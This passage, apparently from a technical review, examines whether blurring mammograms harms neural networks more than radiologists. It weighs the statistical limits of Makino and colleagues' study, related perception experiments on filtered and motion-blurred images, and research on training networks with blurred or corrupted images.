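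Makino and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, which they define as a relationship within subgroups that disappears or reverses when researchers combine the subgroups. In the best-known form, a treatment works better than its rival for both mild and severe cases but looks worse overall because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. Such an imbalance can't explain the mammography result, since the radiologists and networks read the same exams. If the networks had lost more of their hits on both types of lesion, they would also have lost more overall.

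The pooled result therefore means that either blur hurt radiologists more than networks on microcalcifications, which fits what happened under mild blur, or the pooled comparison was too noisy to reveal a real difference. This reasoning is exact for hit rates but only approximate for the measures that Makino and colleagues used. Any single figure for how much blur hurts a network compared with a radiologist would also depend on the mix of lesions. In a set of exams with more microcalcifications, blur could appear to hurt radiologists more than networks.

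Dividing the cases into finer groups might reveal more differences, but the study had too few cases for that. For example, it included only 6 benign and 4 malignant architectural distortions.

### What thirty cancers can establish

The five copies of a network provide 150 readings of malignant soft tissue lesions at each level of blur, compared with about 33 from the radiologists, so a loss of the same size is easier to detect in the networks.

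Combining levels of blur helps only somewhat. Pooling all eight blurred levels gives about 267 radiologist readings, but there are still only 33 on sharp images to compare them with. For a hit rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points. Comparing the sharp images and the four mildest blurs with the four most severe gives a more even split, with 167 readings against 133, and a standard error of about 6 points. A 95% confidence interval would still extend about 11 points either side of the estimate. Flat results across all nine levels would make a collapse in the radiologists' performance very unlikely, but their hit rate could still have fallen by five or ten points.

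The networks' 150 readings provide less evidence than the same number of readings from five independent readers would, because the five copies are so similar that they probably make many of the same mistakes. They learned from the same exams and shared part of their starting weights. In Wu and colleagues' work, the area under the curve for copies of the image-only DMV had a standard deviation of only 0.008.

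Adding more readers would not solve the shortage of cases either. Suppose blur made a network miss 6 of the 30 cancers it had caught on sharp images. That is 20%, but with so few cancers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 39%. Blur may really make the networks miss more cancers, but how many more is still very uncertain.

Benign lesions create a further problem because the statistical model estimates one effect of blur for the whole soft tissue group, which includes up to 129 benign lesions, about four for every malignant case. Suppose that radiologists call 60% of the cancers and 20% of the benign lesions malignant, and that blur lowers the rate for cancers to 36% without changing the rate for benign lesions. The benign lesions would supply about three-quarters of the information in the estimate, so the model would estimate that radiologists' hit rate for cancers fell only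 to about 54% instead of 36%.

Blur might even push the two rates in opposite directions by hiding the spikes of a cancer and softening the smooth margin of a benign mass. The model cannot represent this, and separability would not reveal it either, because it comes from the model's simulated answers. The flat results for confidence and separability are therefore not two independent pieces of evidence.

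The microcalcification results suggest that this problem didn't hide every effect, because that group also had about four benign lesions for each malignant one, and the model still detected the radiologists' loss. But fading specks probably make both benign and malignant calcifications seem less suspicious, so the effects would add up instead of diluting each other. The simplest check would be to count the radiologists' hits and false alarms at each level of blur from their published answers, without any model. NYU's data catalogue lists the answers as free to download.

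### How the radiologists saw the images

The radiologists worked under somewhat different conditions from those in a clinic. Makino and colleagues joined all the images from an exam into one large picture, with the views from above in the top row and the side views below, and let each radiologist choose which screen to use.

This could have hidden some of the effect of mild blur. Two images of the size GMIC uses, stacked vertically, are 5,888 pixels tall. If a radiologist fits both on a screen 2,000 pixels tall, each screen pixel covers about three image pixels in each direction. If each image pixel covers 0.1 mm of the breast, the finest pattern the screen can show repeats every 0.6 mm. The display would already have discarded much of the detail that a mild filter removes, so the sharp and mildly blurred versions would look almost the same.

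Radiologists can recover the detail by zooming in, and at least some seem to have done so, because their separability for microcalcifications fell even under milder blur. But they may zoom in mainly where they suspect calcifications and judge a large mass from the full view. Blur as severe as 4 mm would be visible with or without zooming, so the display can't explain why their results for soft tissue lesions stayed flat at the most severe levels.

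Wu and colleagues asked their readers for a probability of cancer from 0% to 100%, whereas Makino and colleagues asked for a yes or no. A radiologist who is 90% sure of a cancer on the sharp image and 60% sure on a blurred one might say yes both times, but the networks' scores would reflect a change like that. Graded answers from the radiologists would have made the comparison with the networks more even, and might have shown that blur lowered the radiologists' confidence before it caused errors.

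All the exams came from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. The networks were trained on exams from the same institution, so its sharp images were the conditions that suited them best. Images from other hospitals may differ in sharpness even without added blur, and the study doesn't show how the networks or the radiologists would respond to them.

### Networks from 2019 and 2020

Wu and colleagues published DMV in 2019. *Globally-Aware Multiple Instance Classifier for Breast Cancer Screening* (2019) presented a first version of GMIC, and the version with the final combining layer followed in 2020. The networks were two to three years old when Makino and colleagues published their article in April 2022. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025), which presents a system that combines 2D and 3D breast images, cites both as earlier work.

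The blurring study shows that two well-performing networks of that period depended on fine detail in a way that these ten radiologists apparently did not. The result may not apply to later systems, which may have learned from more varied images or have a different design.

The university's announcement, which the Association of American Universities reprinted as *Radiologists, AI Systems Show Differences in Breast-Cancer Screenings*, made the finding sound broader than it was. In it, Krzysztof Geras, one of the researchers, describes what "AI systems" consider, although the team had tested two related networks. The announcement also says that radiologists relied mainly on brightness and shape, but the experiment did not vary either separately. Blurring removed fine detail and changed the radiologists' answers little, so the experiment does not show which of the remaining signs they used.

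## Do radiologists really manage without fine detail?

Radiologists can find most masses on a moderately blurred mammogram, although they may raise more false alarms. The same blur makes them miss many more microcalcifications. When they have only half a second to look at an image filtered to leave only coarse structure, they perform close to chance. The mammography study's finding that blur made almost no difference for soft tissue lesions therefore holds only for some tasks and some sizes of detail. Researchers also use "high frequency" for very different sizes of pattern, which makes their results seem to conflict more than they do.

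### Half a second with a filtered mammogram

Radiologists sometimes say that a mammogram looks bad before they have found anything wrong with it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, tested this impression by showing breast radiologists each mammogram for half a second. The radiologists then clicked on the most likely place for a lesion and rated how abnormal the case looked. Half of the 120 cases had a cancer, either a subtle mass or an architectural distortion, and the lesions averaged 18 mm across. The study left out calcifications because spotting a bright white speck in under a second would be a less interesting result.

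In the experiment on spatial frequency, nine radiologists saw every case in three versions: unfiltered, low-pass and high-pass. The low-pass filter removed frequencies above 2 cycles per degree of the visual field, and the high-pass filter removed those below 6.

The radiologists lost most of their ability to tell abnormal cases from normal ones when fine detail was removed, but they did nearly as well without coarse structure as with it. Their d′, where zero means chance, was 1.06 on the full images, 0.96 without coarse structure and 0.26 without fine detail. At these values, a reader who favours neither answer would get about 70%, 68% and 55% of cases right if half were abnormal.

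This looks like the opposite of what Makino and colleagues found for soft tissue lesions. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar look of the low-pass images, since the radiologists had only a few practice trials before judging pictures unlike any they see at work. The small difference between the full and high-pass images is also uncertain with nine readers, and a real drop in d′ of about 0.4 would fit the data too. But neither problem could easily explain a fall from 1.06 to 0.26.

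A better explanation is that the radiologists were doing a different task. They could not locate the lesions, as their clicks landed on them no more often than chance would predict. In another experiment, fifteen radiologists rated single breasts. Their d′ was 1.16 for breasts with a lesion, and still 0.59 for the healthy breast of a woman whose other breast had cancer. Eleven radiologists also did slightly better than chance on small lesion-free patches from women with cancer, with a d′ between 0.33 and 0.40.

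The radiologists were therefore responding, at least partly, to something spread through the breast tissue. Evans and colleagues checked whether it was breast density, but two other radiologists' density ratings had almost no correlation with the abnormality ratings. They suggest the radiologists were responding to some aspect of the tissue's overall texture, which shows best in fine detail.

In the mammography study, by contrast, the radiologists had time to search the image, zoom in and compare the two breasts. Even without a first impression, a radiologist may find the mass a few seconds later. The half-second experiments show that radiologists can use fine detail in cases without calcifications. Quick judgements seem to depend on that detail, but the experiments do not show that careful readings do.

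### Removing coarse structure instead

Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, kept the half-second viewing time but used only high-pass filters, with four cutoffs. Of their 120 mammograms, 60 were normal, 20 had an obvious cancer and 20 had a subtle one. The other 20 were "priors", which had no visible cancer but came from women who developed the disease within about three years. Thirty-four radiologists each judged the whole set unfiltered and then under two of the four filters, in random order, so a different group of readers tested each filter.

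The table converts the cutoffs into distances on the breast. In the online version of the experiment, each picture was 10 degrees tall. If a picture shows 240 mm of breast from top to bottom, each degree covers 24 mm, and a pattern of 0.5 cycles per degree repeats every 48 mm. The d′ values are estimates for all the abnormal cases together, from a statistical model that allows for differences between readers.

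| Filter cutoff (cycles per degree) | Wavelength on the breast | Readers | Estimated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | – | 34 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 48 mm | 21 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 24 mm | 15 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 16 mm | 13 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 12 mm | 19 | 0.32 |

Earlier studies had measured a d′ of only about 0.22 on priors. The 0.5 filter raised d′ on these cases by 0.646, and the 1.5 filter raised it by 0.499. The 0.5 filter made no clear difference to performance on visible cancers, but the 1.5 filter lowered d′ on the subtle ones by 0.453. The filters at 1 and 2 cycles per degree lowered overall performance and did not help with any type of case.

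The radiologists did much better with the 1.5 filter than with the 1 filter, even though the 1.5 filter removes everything the 1 filter does and more. Raat and Evans suggest that the patterns between 1 and 1.5 cycles per degree contain some useful signal but also noise that hides early signs of cancer.

Chance is another possible explanation. Only 13 radiologists tried the 1.5 filter and 15 tried the 1 filter, and all of them judged the same 20 priors. The statistical model accounts for differences in skill between readers but not for differences in difficulty between mammograms, so we can't infer from its p-values whether the gains would appear with a different set of priors. The 0.5 result is more believable because more readers tried that filter and it did not reduce their performance on subtle cancers, but it needs repeating too.

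Raat and Evans also brightened the filtered images and evened out their contrast. This made faint detail easier to see but gave it more weight than it has in an ordinary mammogram. They acknowledge that this makes the experiment less informative about normal reading.

If the gains are real, very coarse variations in brightness can hide useful information from radiologists. That would strengthen the case that radiologists use finer patterns. It would not show whether they need the finest ones, because every filter in this experiment kept those.

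### Different sizes under the same name

Every cutoff in the table is coarser than the strongest blur in the mammography study, which had a wavelength of 4 mm. For example, a pattern that repeats every 8 mm counts as fine detail for Raat and Evans, since it passes through even their 2 cycles per degree filter, but as coarse structure for Makino and colleagues, whose strongest blur leaves it with 88% of its contrast.

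The radiologists may never have seen the finest detail. A picture 10 degrees tall, seen from 57 cm, is about 10 cm high. On a screen with pixels 0.2 mm wide, 240 mm of breast is shown with 500 pixels, so the finest pattern the picture can show repeats about every 1 mm. The milder filters in the mammography study mostly remove patterns finer than that.

In the half-second experiment of 2016, Evans and colleagues used a 17-inch screen, on which a mammogram could have been up to about 20 degrees tall. By the same conversion, each degree would then cover 12 mm of breast, so the low-pass filter would have removed everything finer than 6 mm, and the high-pass filter everything coarser than 2 mm. If the mammograms were only 10 degrees tall, these limits would double to 12 mm and 4 mm.

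At either size, the low-pass images had lost much more detail than the blurriest images in the mammography study. A pattern that repeats every 5 mm keeps 73% of its contrast under the strongest Gaussian blur, but the low-pass filter used by Evans and colleagues removed it completely. Patterns a few millimetres wide, such as the edge of a mass, therefore survived only in the Gaussian-blurred images, which could explain why radiologists did well on those and badly on the low-pass images.

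Radiologists reached a d′ of 0.96 on high-pass images, using only patterns finer than 2 to 4 mm. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that they ignore fine detail. The strongest Gaussian blur leaves 14% of the contrast at 2 mm and almost none at 1 mm, so it removes much of what these radiologists were using. Their answers might still stay the same after blurring if coarser signs can replace the missing detail, which is more likely when they have time to look for those signs. Researchers could test this by showing radiologists Gaussian-blurred mammograms, at the severities that Makino and colleagues chose, for half a second and then for as long as they like.

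### When readers have time to search

Research on motion blur comes closer to clinical reading. *The impact of simulated motion blur on lesion detection performance* (Abdullah et al., 2017) measured how many cancers such blur might hide. The study used 248 cases: 62 with malignant microcalcifications, 62 with malignant masses and 124 normal ones. Seven readers with about 15 years' experience each read the whole set three times: once sharp, once with 0.7 mm of simulated motion and once with 1.5 mm. They waited at least two weeks between readings to reduce the chance of remembering the cases.

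The readers could zoom in, and they marked each suspicious place and rated their suspicion from 1 to 10. The figure of merit in the table is the probability that a marked lesion gets a higher rating than a false mark on a normal case, so a perfect score is 1.

| Lesion | Simulated motion | Figure of merit | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications | None | 0.899 | 97.9% | 15.2% |
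| Microcalcifications | 0.7 mm | 0.813 | 86.4% | 15.7% |
| Microcalcifications | 1.5 mm | 0.746 | 76.5% | 13.4% |
| Masses | None | 0.905 | 92.3% | 17.3% |
| Masses | 0.7 mm | 0.869 | 91.9% | 26.7% |
| Masses | 1.5 mm | 0.862 | 90.5% | 22.4% |

Blur harmed the detection of microcalcifications far more than the detection of masses. At 1.5 mm, the readers missed nearly a quarter of the microcalcifications, compared with about 2% on the sharp images, and the figure of merit fell about three and a half times as far as for masses. In the mammography study, blur also lowered radiologists' performance on microcalcifications.

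For masses, the hit rate fell by less than two percentage points, which supports the claim that radiologists can find soft tissue lesions without fine detail. But the figure of merit fell by a small, statistically significant amount. The false-alarm rate rose by 9 points with milder blur and 5 with stronger blur, which suggests that blur made some normal tissue look like a mass. This explanation is tentative because the rise in false alarms was not statistically significant by itself.

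Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate puts these results on roughly the same scale as the mammography study. For masses, the difference was 0.75 on sharp images, 0.65 at 0.7 mm and 0.68 at 1.5 mm. Makino and colleagues found almost no effect on soft tissue lesions, but with only 30 malignant cases they could easily have missed a loss of that size. A small loss for radiologists is therefore more plausible than no loss.

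The type of mass probably matters too. Abdullah and colleagues found that blur caused little difficulty with masses that had clear borders or stood out well from their background. But all seven readers found one faint mass with spikes and indistinct borders on the sharp image, and only five found it at either level of blur. The number who found one cluster of microcalcifications fell further, from seven to three and then to two as blur increased. One mass cannot establish a rule, but it illustrates how a nearly flat average can include lesions that become harder to find.

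The task was also easier in one respect than the mammography study's. Every case was either malignant or normal, so the readers never had to tell a cancer from a benign mass. That distinction often depends on the margin, the part of a mass that blur affects most. A radiologist might detect a blurred mass but misjudge whether it is malignant. Since no neural networks read these images, the experiment tests only the part of the claim about radiologists.

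### Blur also removes grain

X-ray images contain random grain, called noise, because a slightly different number of X-rays reaches each part of the detector. Simulated blur smooths this noise along with the anatomy. Abdullah and colleagues point out that real movement would not smooth the noise, and suggest adding noise back to the blurred images in future work.

The effect could be large. If the grain varies independently from one pixel to the next and each pixel covers 0.1 mm, a Gaussian blur with a severity of 1 mm cuts the grain to about 18% of its original strength. A mass 5 mm across keeps practically all the contrast at its centre, so it would stand out more clearly from the grain after blurring. A microcalcification 0.2 mm across would not, because it loses about as much contrast as the grain does.

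The human eye already averages over the area of a large mass, so the benefit to a radiologist is probably much smaller than these figures imply. But it might offset some of the harm from losing fine detail. Flat results for soft tissue lesions could then mean that radiologists lost useful detail but gained this benefit in return. If a mammogram blurred because the patient moved, it would lose detail without providing that benefit, so radiologists may cope less well with real blur than with either kind of simulation.

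### Do readers notice that an image is blurred?

Readers often disagree about whether a mammogram is blurred. Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Blurred digital mammography images*, took 20 sharp mammograms and made five blurred copies of each, with simulated motion from 0.2 to 1 mm. Twenty-eight people judged all 120 images on both a 5-megapixel monitor, the kind radiologists use for diagnosis, and a 2.3-megapixel monitor, the kind radiographers use to check images after taking them.

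Agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.48 on the better monitor and 0.11 on the other. The mean, 0.26, is weak evidence of how well radiologists judge blur at their usual screens, because it includes the poorer monitor, 26 of the 28 observers were radiographers, and the observers were not allowed to zoom in or adjust the contrast. Later work cites it as evidence that people judge blur poorly.

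Much of the disagreement came from mild blur. The observers recognised all the sharp images as sharp. The recall rates that Ma and colleagues report imply that, on the better monitor, the observers missed the blur in about 31% of the images with 0.4 mm of motion but only 2% of those with 1 mm. On the poorer monitor, they missed it in about 43% and 22%, respectively.

Real blur is harder to judge because it may affect only part of the breast. In *Technical feasibility of automated blur detection in digital mammography*, a radiologist with more than 35 years' experience and a senior trainee examined 159 mammograms from patients. The radiologist labelled 32 of them as blurred, and the trainee agreed on only 17 of those (53%). The trainee agreed on 95% of the images the radiologist considered sharp. Their overall kappa was 0.54.

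Blur can affect readers even when they don't notice it. Abdullah and colleagues chose 0.7 mm as their milder level because earlier work had found that it was the smallest amount of blur people could see with that type of simulation. It still lowered the hit rate for microcalcifications by more than 11 points. A reader who doesn't realise an image is blurred may have no reason to ask for another one.

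### The 0.4 mm threshold

Makino and colleagues decided which levels of blur radiologists could see by comparing the filter severities directly with the 0.4 mm threshold for visible movement, even though filter severity is a wavelength and the threshold is a distance moved.

One way to compare them is to match how widely each kind of blur spreads a point, as measured by the standard deviation, sigma. If movement smears a point evenly over a distance L, then

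sigma = L / √12

For L = 0.4 mm, sigma is 0.115 mm. A Gaussian filter with the same sigma has a severity of 2π × 0.115, or about 0.7 mm. By this conversion, the two levels of motion that Abdullah and colleagues tested correspond to severities of about 1.3 and 2.7 mm, well within the range of the mammography study.

The motion simulations, however, did not smear points evenly. Abdullah and colleagues describe a mask whose stated distance is a radius equal to three standard deviations (sigma). If the 0.4 mm threshold came from a mask like that, sigma would be 0.133 mm and the matching severity would be 0.84 mm. If 0.4 mm was instead the full width of the mask, the severity would be 0.42 mm, and Makino and colleagues' comparison would be about right by accident.

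The threshold is also uncertain. The first experiment to measure it relied on two expert readers and found 0.4 mm for Gaussian blur, but 0.7 and 0.8 mm for two other simulations. Ma and colleagues later supported 0.4 mm, partly by calculating that a 0.2 mm movement seen from 75 cm spans 55 arc seconds, just under the 60 that a person with normal sight can resolve. The next level they tested was 0.4 mm, so the true limit could lie between the two, and it would be lower for someone sitting closer.

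Evidence from real mammograms suggests a similar scale. *Technical feasibility of automated blur detection in digital mammography* cites a finding that blur weakens patterns that repeat every 0.4 to 0.6 mm (1.6 to 2.4 cycles per mm). A filter with a severity of 0.7 mm would preserve a little over a third of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every 0.5 mm, while one with a severity of 0.33 mm would preserve 80%.

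A cautious reader would therefore set aside the mammography study's results for soft tissue lesions at severities below about 0.8 mm, and perhaps below 1.3 mm, the severity that corresponds to the higher threshold of 0.7 mm. Radiologists may not have been able to see blur that mild, so we can learn little from their unchanged answers about whether they could do without the missing detail.

The main conclusion still holds under this stricter limit. At a severity of 4 mm, the blur spreads each point about as far as 2.2 mm of even movement would, which is more than the 1.7 mm of movement that researchers have measured in mammography paddles. Blur that strong is impossible to overlook, yet the radiologists' results for soft tissue lesions still barely changed.

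## Do networks fail on blurred images because information is missing or because the images are unfamiliar?

For soft tissue lesions, networks seem to fail mainly because blurred images are unfamiliar. When Makino and colleagues trained networks on blurred mammograms, blur no longer made the networks worse at separating malignant from non-malignant cases. For microcalcifications, the same training helped only slightly, so blur probably removed detail that the networks needed.

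Unfamiliarity is a form of dataset shift, a difference between the images a network learns from and those it later classifies. Information loss means the blurred image no longer contains enough evidence for the right answer, so more training would not help.

### Splitting the loss in two

Researchers can separate the two causes by training a network on blurred images and testing it on blurred images:

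total loss = (S − B) = (R − B) + (S − R)

S is the accuracy of a network trained and tested on sharp images, B is the accuracy of the same network on blurred images, and R is the accuracy on blurred images after training on blur. The accuracy that this training recovers, R − B, was lost to dataset shift, because the blurred images were unfamiliar. Information loss can explain at most the remaining gap, S − R, since better training might recover more.

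In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) measured how blur affects networks' recognition of everyday photographs. They fine-tuned VGG-16, a network already trained on sharp photographs from the ImageNet collection, by training it for three more passes on a mixture of sharp and out-of-focus versions. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five. They also fine-tuned a network for segmentation, which means labelling every pixel with the object it belongs to, and scored it by how well the predicted and true regions overlapped.

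| Task | Sharp, before | Heavy blur, before | Heavy blur, after | Sharp, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object | 90.88% | 60.97% | 87.01% | 90.59% |
| Segmentation | 70.0% | 23.1% | 43.0% | 68.2% |

In the naming task, blur lowered performance by 29.9 percentage points and fine-tuning recovered 26.0, so missing information accounts for at most 3.9 points. In segmentation, fine-tuning recovered less than half of the loss. Vasiljevic and colleagues explain that blur smears brightness across the boundaries that the network has to find. Whether the same blur leaves enough information can therefore depend on the task.

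### Retraining the mammography networks

Makino and colleagues repeated their experiment with networks trained and tested on images with the same filtering. For soft tissue lesions, this greatly reduced the effect of blur on predictive confidence, and class separability stayed about as high as for networks trained on sharp images, even with severe filtering. The researchers concluded that the original loss came mainly from dataset shift, the difference between training and test images, and that fine detail in these lesions is "largely dispensable".

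For microcalcifications, blur still lowered both measures after retraining, particularly under the most severe filters. Makino and colleagues attribute this to information loss. Their statistical evidence is weak because it again rests on p-values calculated from simulated answers. Cancers are rare in screening, so a shortage of training examples could also have limited the recovery. But information loss is physically plausible because severe blur nearly erases the specks.

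A Gaussian filter only weakens fine detail, so a retrained network might learn to amplify what remains rather than rely on coarse structure. Vasiljevic and colleagues showed that blurred photographs can still contain usable detail. When they reversed the blur with a program that was given the exact blur applied, the original network's accuracy rose from 61.57% to 87.00%. If the retrained mammography networks had recovered fine detail this well, their results for microcalcifications should have recovered too. The networks probably used coarse structure to judge soft tissue lesions.

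Networks trained on sharp mammograms used fine detail in soft tissue lesions because it was available and helped them predict the labels. Networks of the same design could learn to manage without that detail when retrained, so the sensitivity to blur came from the training images and not from a fixed limit of the design. Makino and colleagues suggest that networks may differ from radiologists because of a built-in tendency to favour texture over shape, but the retraining result implies that training can overcome any such tendency for this task.

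Retraining also doesn't show why the original networks failed. They may have relied on fine detail as evidence of cancer. Or they may have relied partly on coarse structure, but blur changed the output of their early layers so much that the later layers could no longer use that structure. Both would count as dataset shift, and retraining could fix both.

Experiments with photographs offer some support for the first explanation. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) showed networks striped patterns and recorded which spatial frequencies produced the strongest response in each unit. These frequencies were much higher in networks trained only on sharp photographs than in networks trained with strong blur. A similar test on the mammography networks would show whether retraining also shifted their strongest responses towards coarse structure.

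### Which network is the fair rival to a radiologist?

Makino and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between comparing radiologists with networks trained on sharp images and with networks trained on blurred ones is debatable, because retraining radiologists is impractical. They report both comparisons and say their main conclusions do not depend on the choice.

That is hard to reconcile with the paper's results. For soft tissue lesions, blur has little effect on either the retrained networks or the radiologists, so the gap in separability largely disappears. For microcalcifications, blur affects the retrained networks less than it affects the radiologists. The main finding therefore holds only for networks trained in the usual way, on sharp images.

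A hospital that wants to know how its current network will handle blurred mammograms should test that network as it is, while a researcher who wants to know whether blurred mammograms still contain enough evidence should test a network retrained on blurred images.

Neither network's training closely matches a radiologist's experience. A network trained only on sharp images was never exposed to blur, whereas people, as Jang and Tong point out, see it every day at the edges of the visual field and in objects nearer or farther than the one in focus. But a network trained on images blurred with the same filter as the test images has an advantage over radiologists, who could not prepare for a particular level of blur.

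A network trained on a mixture of sharp images and different blurs would be a closer match, and the photograph experiments suggest it would lose little by being less specialised. Vasiljevic and colleagues' mixed network scored 87.01% on heavy blur, compared with 88.43% for one fine-tuned only on that blur, which scored 16.10% on sharp photographs. Makino and colleagues suggest that the retrained networks' robustness on microcalcifications could be a significant advantage in clinical practice. But a hospital doesn't know in advance how blurred the next mammogram will be, so it would need a network that copes with the whole range.

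Researchers could also make the comparison fairer by letting radiologists practice on blurred cases with feedback. If the radiologists then did better on microcalcifications, some of their original drop in performance would have come from unfamiliarity too.

### People and networks on blurred photographs

An early paper, *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), reported that blur and noise harmed every network tested, while compression and reduced contrast did little damage. It proposed training on low-quality images, but warned that this might make networks worse on good ones.

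Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, then asked whether networks failed because blur and noise had removed information. To find out, they tested whether people could still recognise the pictures. They recruited 15 people online to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds, with sharp example photographs to consult as they answered. Each photograph first appeared at its most distorted. If the person chose the wrong breed, a less distorted version appeared later. The researchers tested three networks in the same way.

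People and networks did about equally well on sharp photographs, but people did much better on blurred and noisy ones. Fine-tuning the networks on distorted images helped, but they still did worse than people. Since people could still name many of the breeds, the blurred photographs must have contained information that the networks failed to use. The radiologists' results for soft tissue lesions support the same conclusion.

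Dodge and Karam's networks recovered less than those of Vasiljevic and colleagues, possibly because they were trained on only 25 photographs per breed, whereas Vasiljevic and colleagues used the full ImageNet training set of more than a million. A network's failure to recover after training on few examples is therefore weak evidence that information is missing from the blurred images.

Networks can even outperform people with enough training. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) collected 82,880 human answers to photographs distorted in twelve ways, including blur, for *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. Networks trained on ordinary photographs did worse than people on most of the distortions. But when the researchers trained new networks from scratch, each on one of several distortions, each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on.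 People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, so these results are limited evidence about careful viewing.

### Does training on one distortion help with others?

The networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on one distortion often failed on others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel's brightness by a random amount, although the two look similar to people. Even networks trained on eight other kinds of distortion got only 11–14% right on whichever of these two kinds of noise was left out of their training. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise got over 70%.

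Jang and Tong found that blur training transferred better to other kinds of image damage. They trained eight network designs in three ways: with sharp photographs only, with a little blur, and with strong blur. The strong-blur training used sharp images and four levels of Gaussian blur in equal proportions. Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of 19 kinds of image damage, including motion blur, several kinds of noise and compression. Strong blur training did not help with reduced contrast, changes in colour saturation, spatter, or simulated fog, frost and snow.

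Jang and Tong present this as evidence against the claim that training on one distortion does not carry over to others. But they looked for an improvement over ordinary training, while Geirhos and colleagues also compared their networks with one trained on the distortion being tested. Blur training could make a network better at handling noise and still leave it much worse at it than a network trained on noise.

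For mammography, the most important question is whether training on Gaussian blur protects a network against real motion blur. Makino and colleagues expect robustness to carry over from one to the other, and Jang and Tong's results support this. In one exception, Vasiljevic and colleagues found that fine-tuning on out-of-focus blur reduced accuracy on horizontal motion blur from 83.32% to 80.66%. Out-of-focus blur spreads detail equally in all directions, while horizontal motion spreads it along one line. Fine-tuning on simulated camera shake, which follows irregular paths, raised accuracy on the same motion blur to 88.52%. This is a good reason to include simulated movement when training a mammography network to handle patient movement.

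Blur training would probably not protect a network against every difference between hospitals. Jang and Tong's results suggest that it would help little if another hospital's mammograms had a different contrast.

### When to show the blurred images

Networks can train on a mix of sharp and blurred images throughout, or on blurred images first and sharp ones later, which mimics how a baby's vision develops. Jang and Tong report that in their earlier work, networks trained from blurred to sharp soon lost their ability to recognise blurred objects. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* likewise found that mixed training gave the most human-like tolerance of blur, and that moving from blurred to sharp images brought little benefit.

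*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) gives more support to starting training with blurred images. One of its schedules has 13 passes through the training data with stronger blur, 27 with milder blur and 160 with sharp images. The method reduced average error on corrupted photographs by up to 8.30% on one benchmark and 4.43% on another. These averages cover many kinds of corruption, so they could improve even if a network forgot some of what it had learned about blur.

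Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, also started training on images with low contrast and weak colour, and reported greater resistance to image damage. Depending on the settings, accuracy on sharp photographs rose from 62.99% to 65.03% or, in a version that relied more on shape, fell by 4.3 percentage points.

The drop in performance on sharp images therefore varies with the method. It was only 0.3 points in Vasiljevic and colleagues' main naming experiment, but almost 3 points when they enlarged the photographs before giving them to the network. In cancer screening, where most images are sharp, even a small drop could outweigh the improvement on the few that are blurred.

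### Training medical networks on corrupted images

Augmentation means adding altered copies of images to a network's training data. In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) tested it on 12 sets of medical images, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. They simulated faults that each type of image might have, such as motion blur in ultrasound and air bubbles on microscope slides, and used the altered images both to train and to test networks.

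To test whether training on some types of fault helped with others, they sorted the faults into five types, including blur, and tested networks on types left out of training. They also tried RandAugment, a general method that varies properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness. The table shows the area under the ROC curve on corrupted images, multiplied by 100, and the gain from each method.

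| Training | Average of 12 sets | Breast ultrasound | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 84.1 | 73.4 | 66.2 |
| RandAugment | +3.9 | +6.7 | +3.2 |
| Tailored faults, tested on types left out of training | +4.0 | +8.5 | +4.7 |
| Tailored faults, tested on the same faults | +9.2 | +12.7 | +10.1 |

The average gain fell by more than half when the networks were tested on new types of fault. The remaining gain was almost the same as RandAugment's, so designing realistic faults seems to help mainly when developers correctly predict which ones will occur. Di Salvo and colleagues measured these gains only on corrupted images, so it is unknown whether the training worsened performance on clean ones.

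Developers do not always include blur in training. *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers* (2026) tests small medical networks on MedMNIST-C, which includes blurred images. The training augmentation consists of flips and rotations, plus crops and colour changes for tissue slides.

Training on more clean images can also improve results on corrupted ones. In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) fine-tuned a small part of BioMedCLIP, a model trained to match biomedical images with text. They used up to 10% of the clean images in each training set. They tested the resulting model, RobustMedCLIP, on seven kinds of corruption that it had not trained on, including motion blur. They express errors as a percentage of those made by CLIP, a general-purpose model, on the same images.

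On mammograms with calcifications, fine-tuning reduced the error under motion blur from 99.7% to 65.3% of CLIP's error. But the error on clean mammograms also fell, from 90.1% to 66.7%, so much of the improvement may have come from learning the task better rather than resisting blur better. On microscope images of blood cells, RobustMedCLIP had learned the task well, making only 24.3% as many errors as CLIP on clean images, but corruption removed much of this advantage, raising the figure to 70.1% on average. On corrupted photographs of the retina, it did worse than CLIP in both benchmarks that Imam and colleagues used.

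## Which fine details do networks use, and are they texture?

Nobody has identified the fine details that the mammography networks used to judge soft tissue lesions. Many of them seem to lie outside the areas that radiologists find suspicious. They may be texture, but they could also be edges or traces left by the equipment. The networks may not even have relied on any particular fine detail, and blur may simply have disrupted their processing.

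### Blurring inside and outside the suspicious areas

Makino and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out where in the image this detail was. Seven radiologists read 120 sharp exams from the original 720, including every exam with a cancer. When they judged a breast malignant, they drew up to three boxes, called regions of interest, around the most suspicious features on each view. A template of 250 by 250 pixels in the corner of the image showed them how large each box should be.

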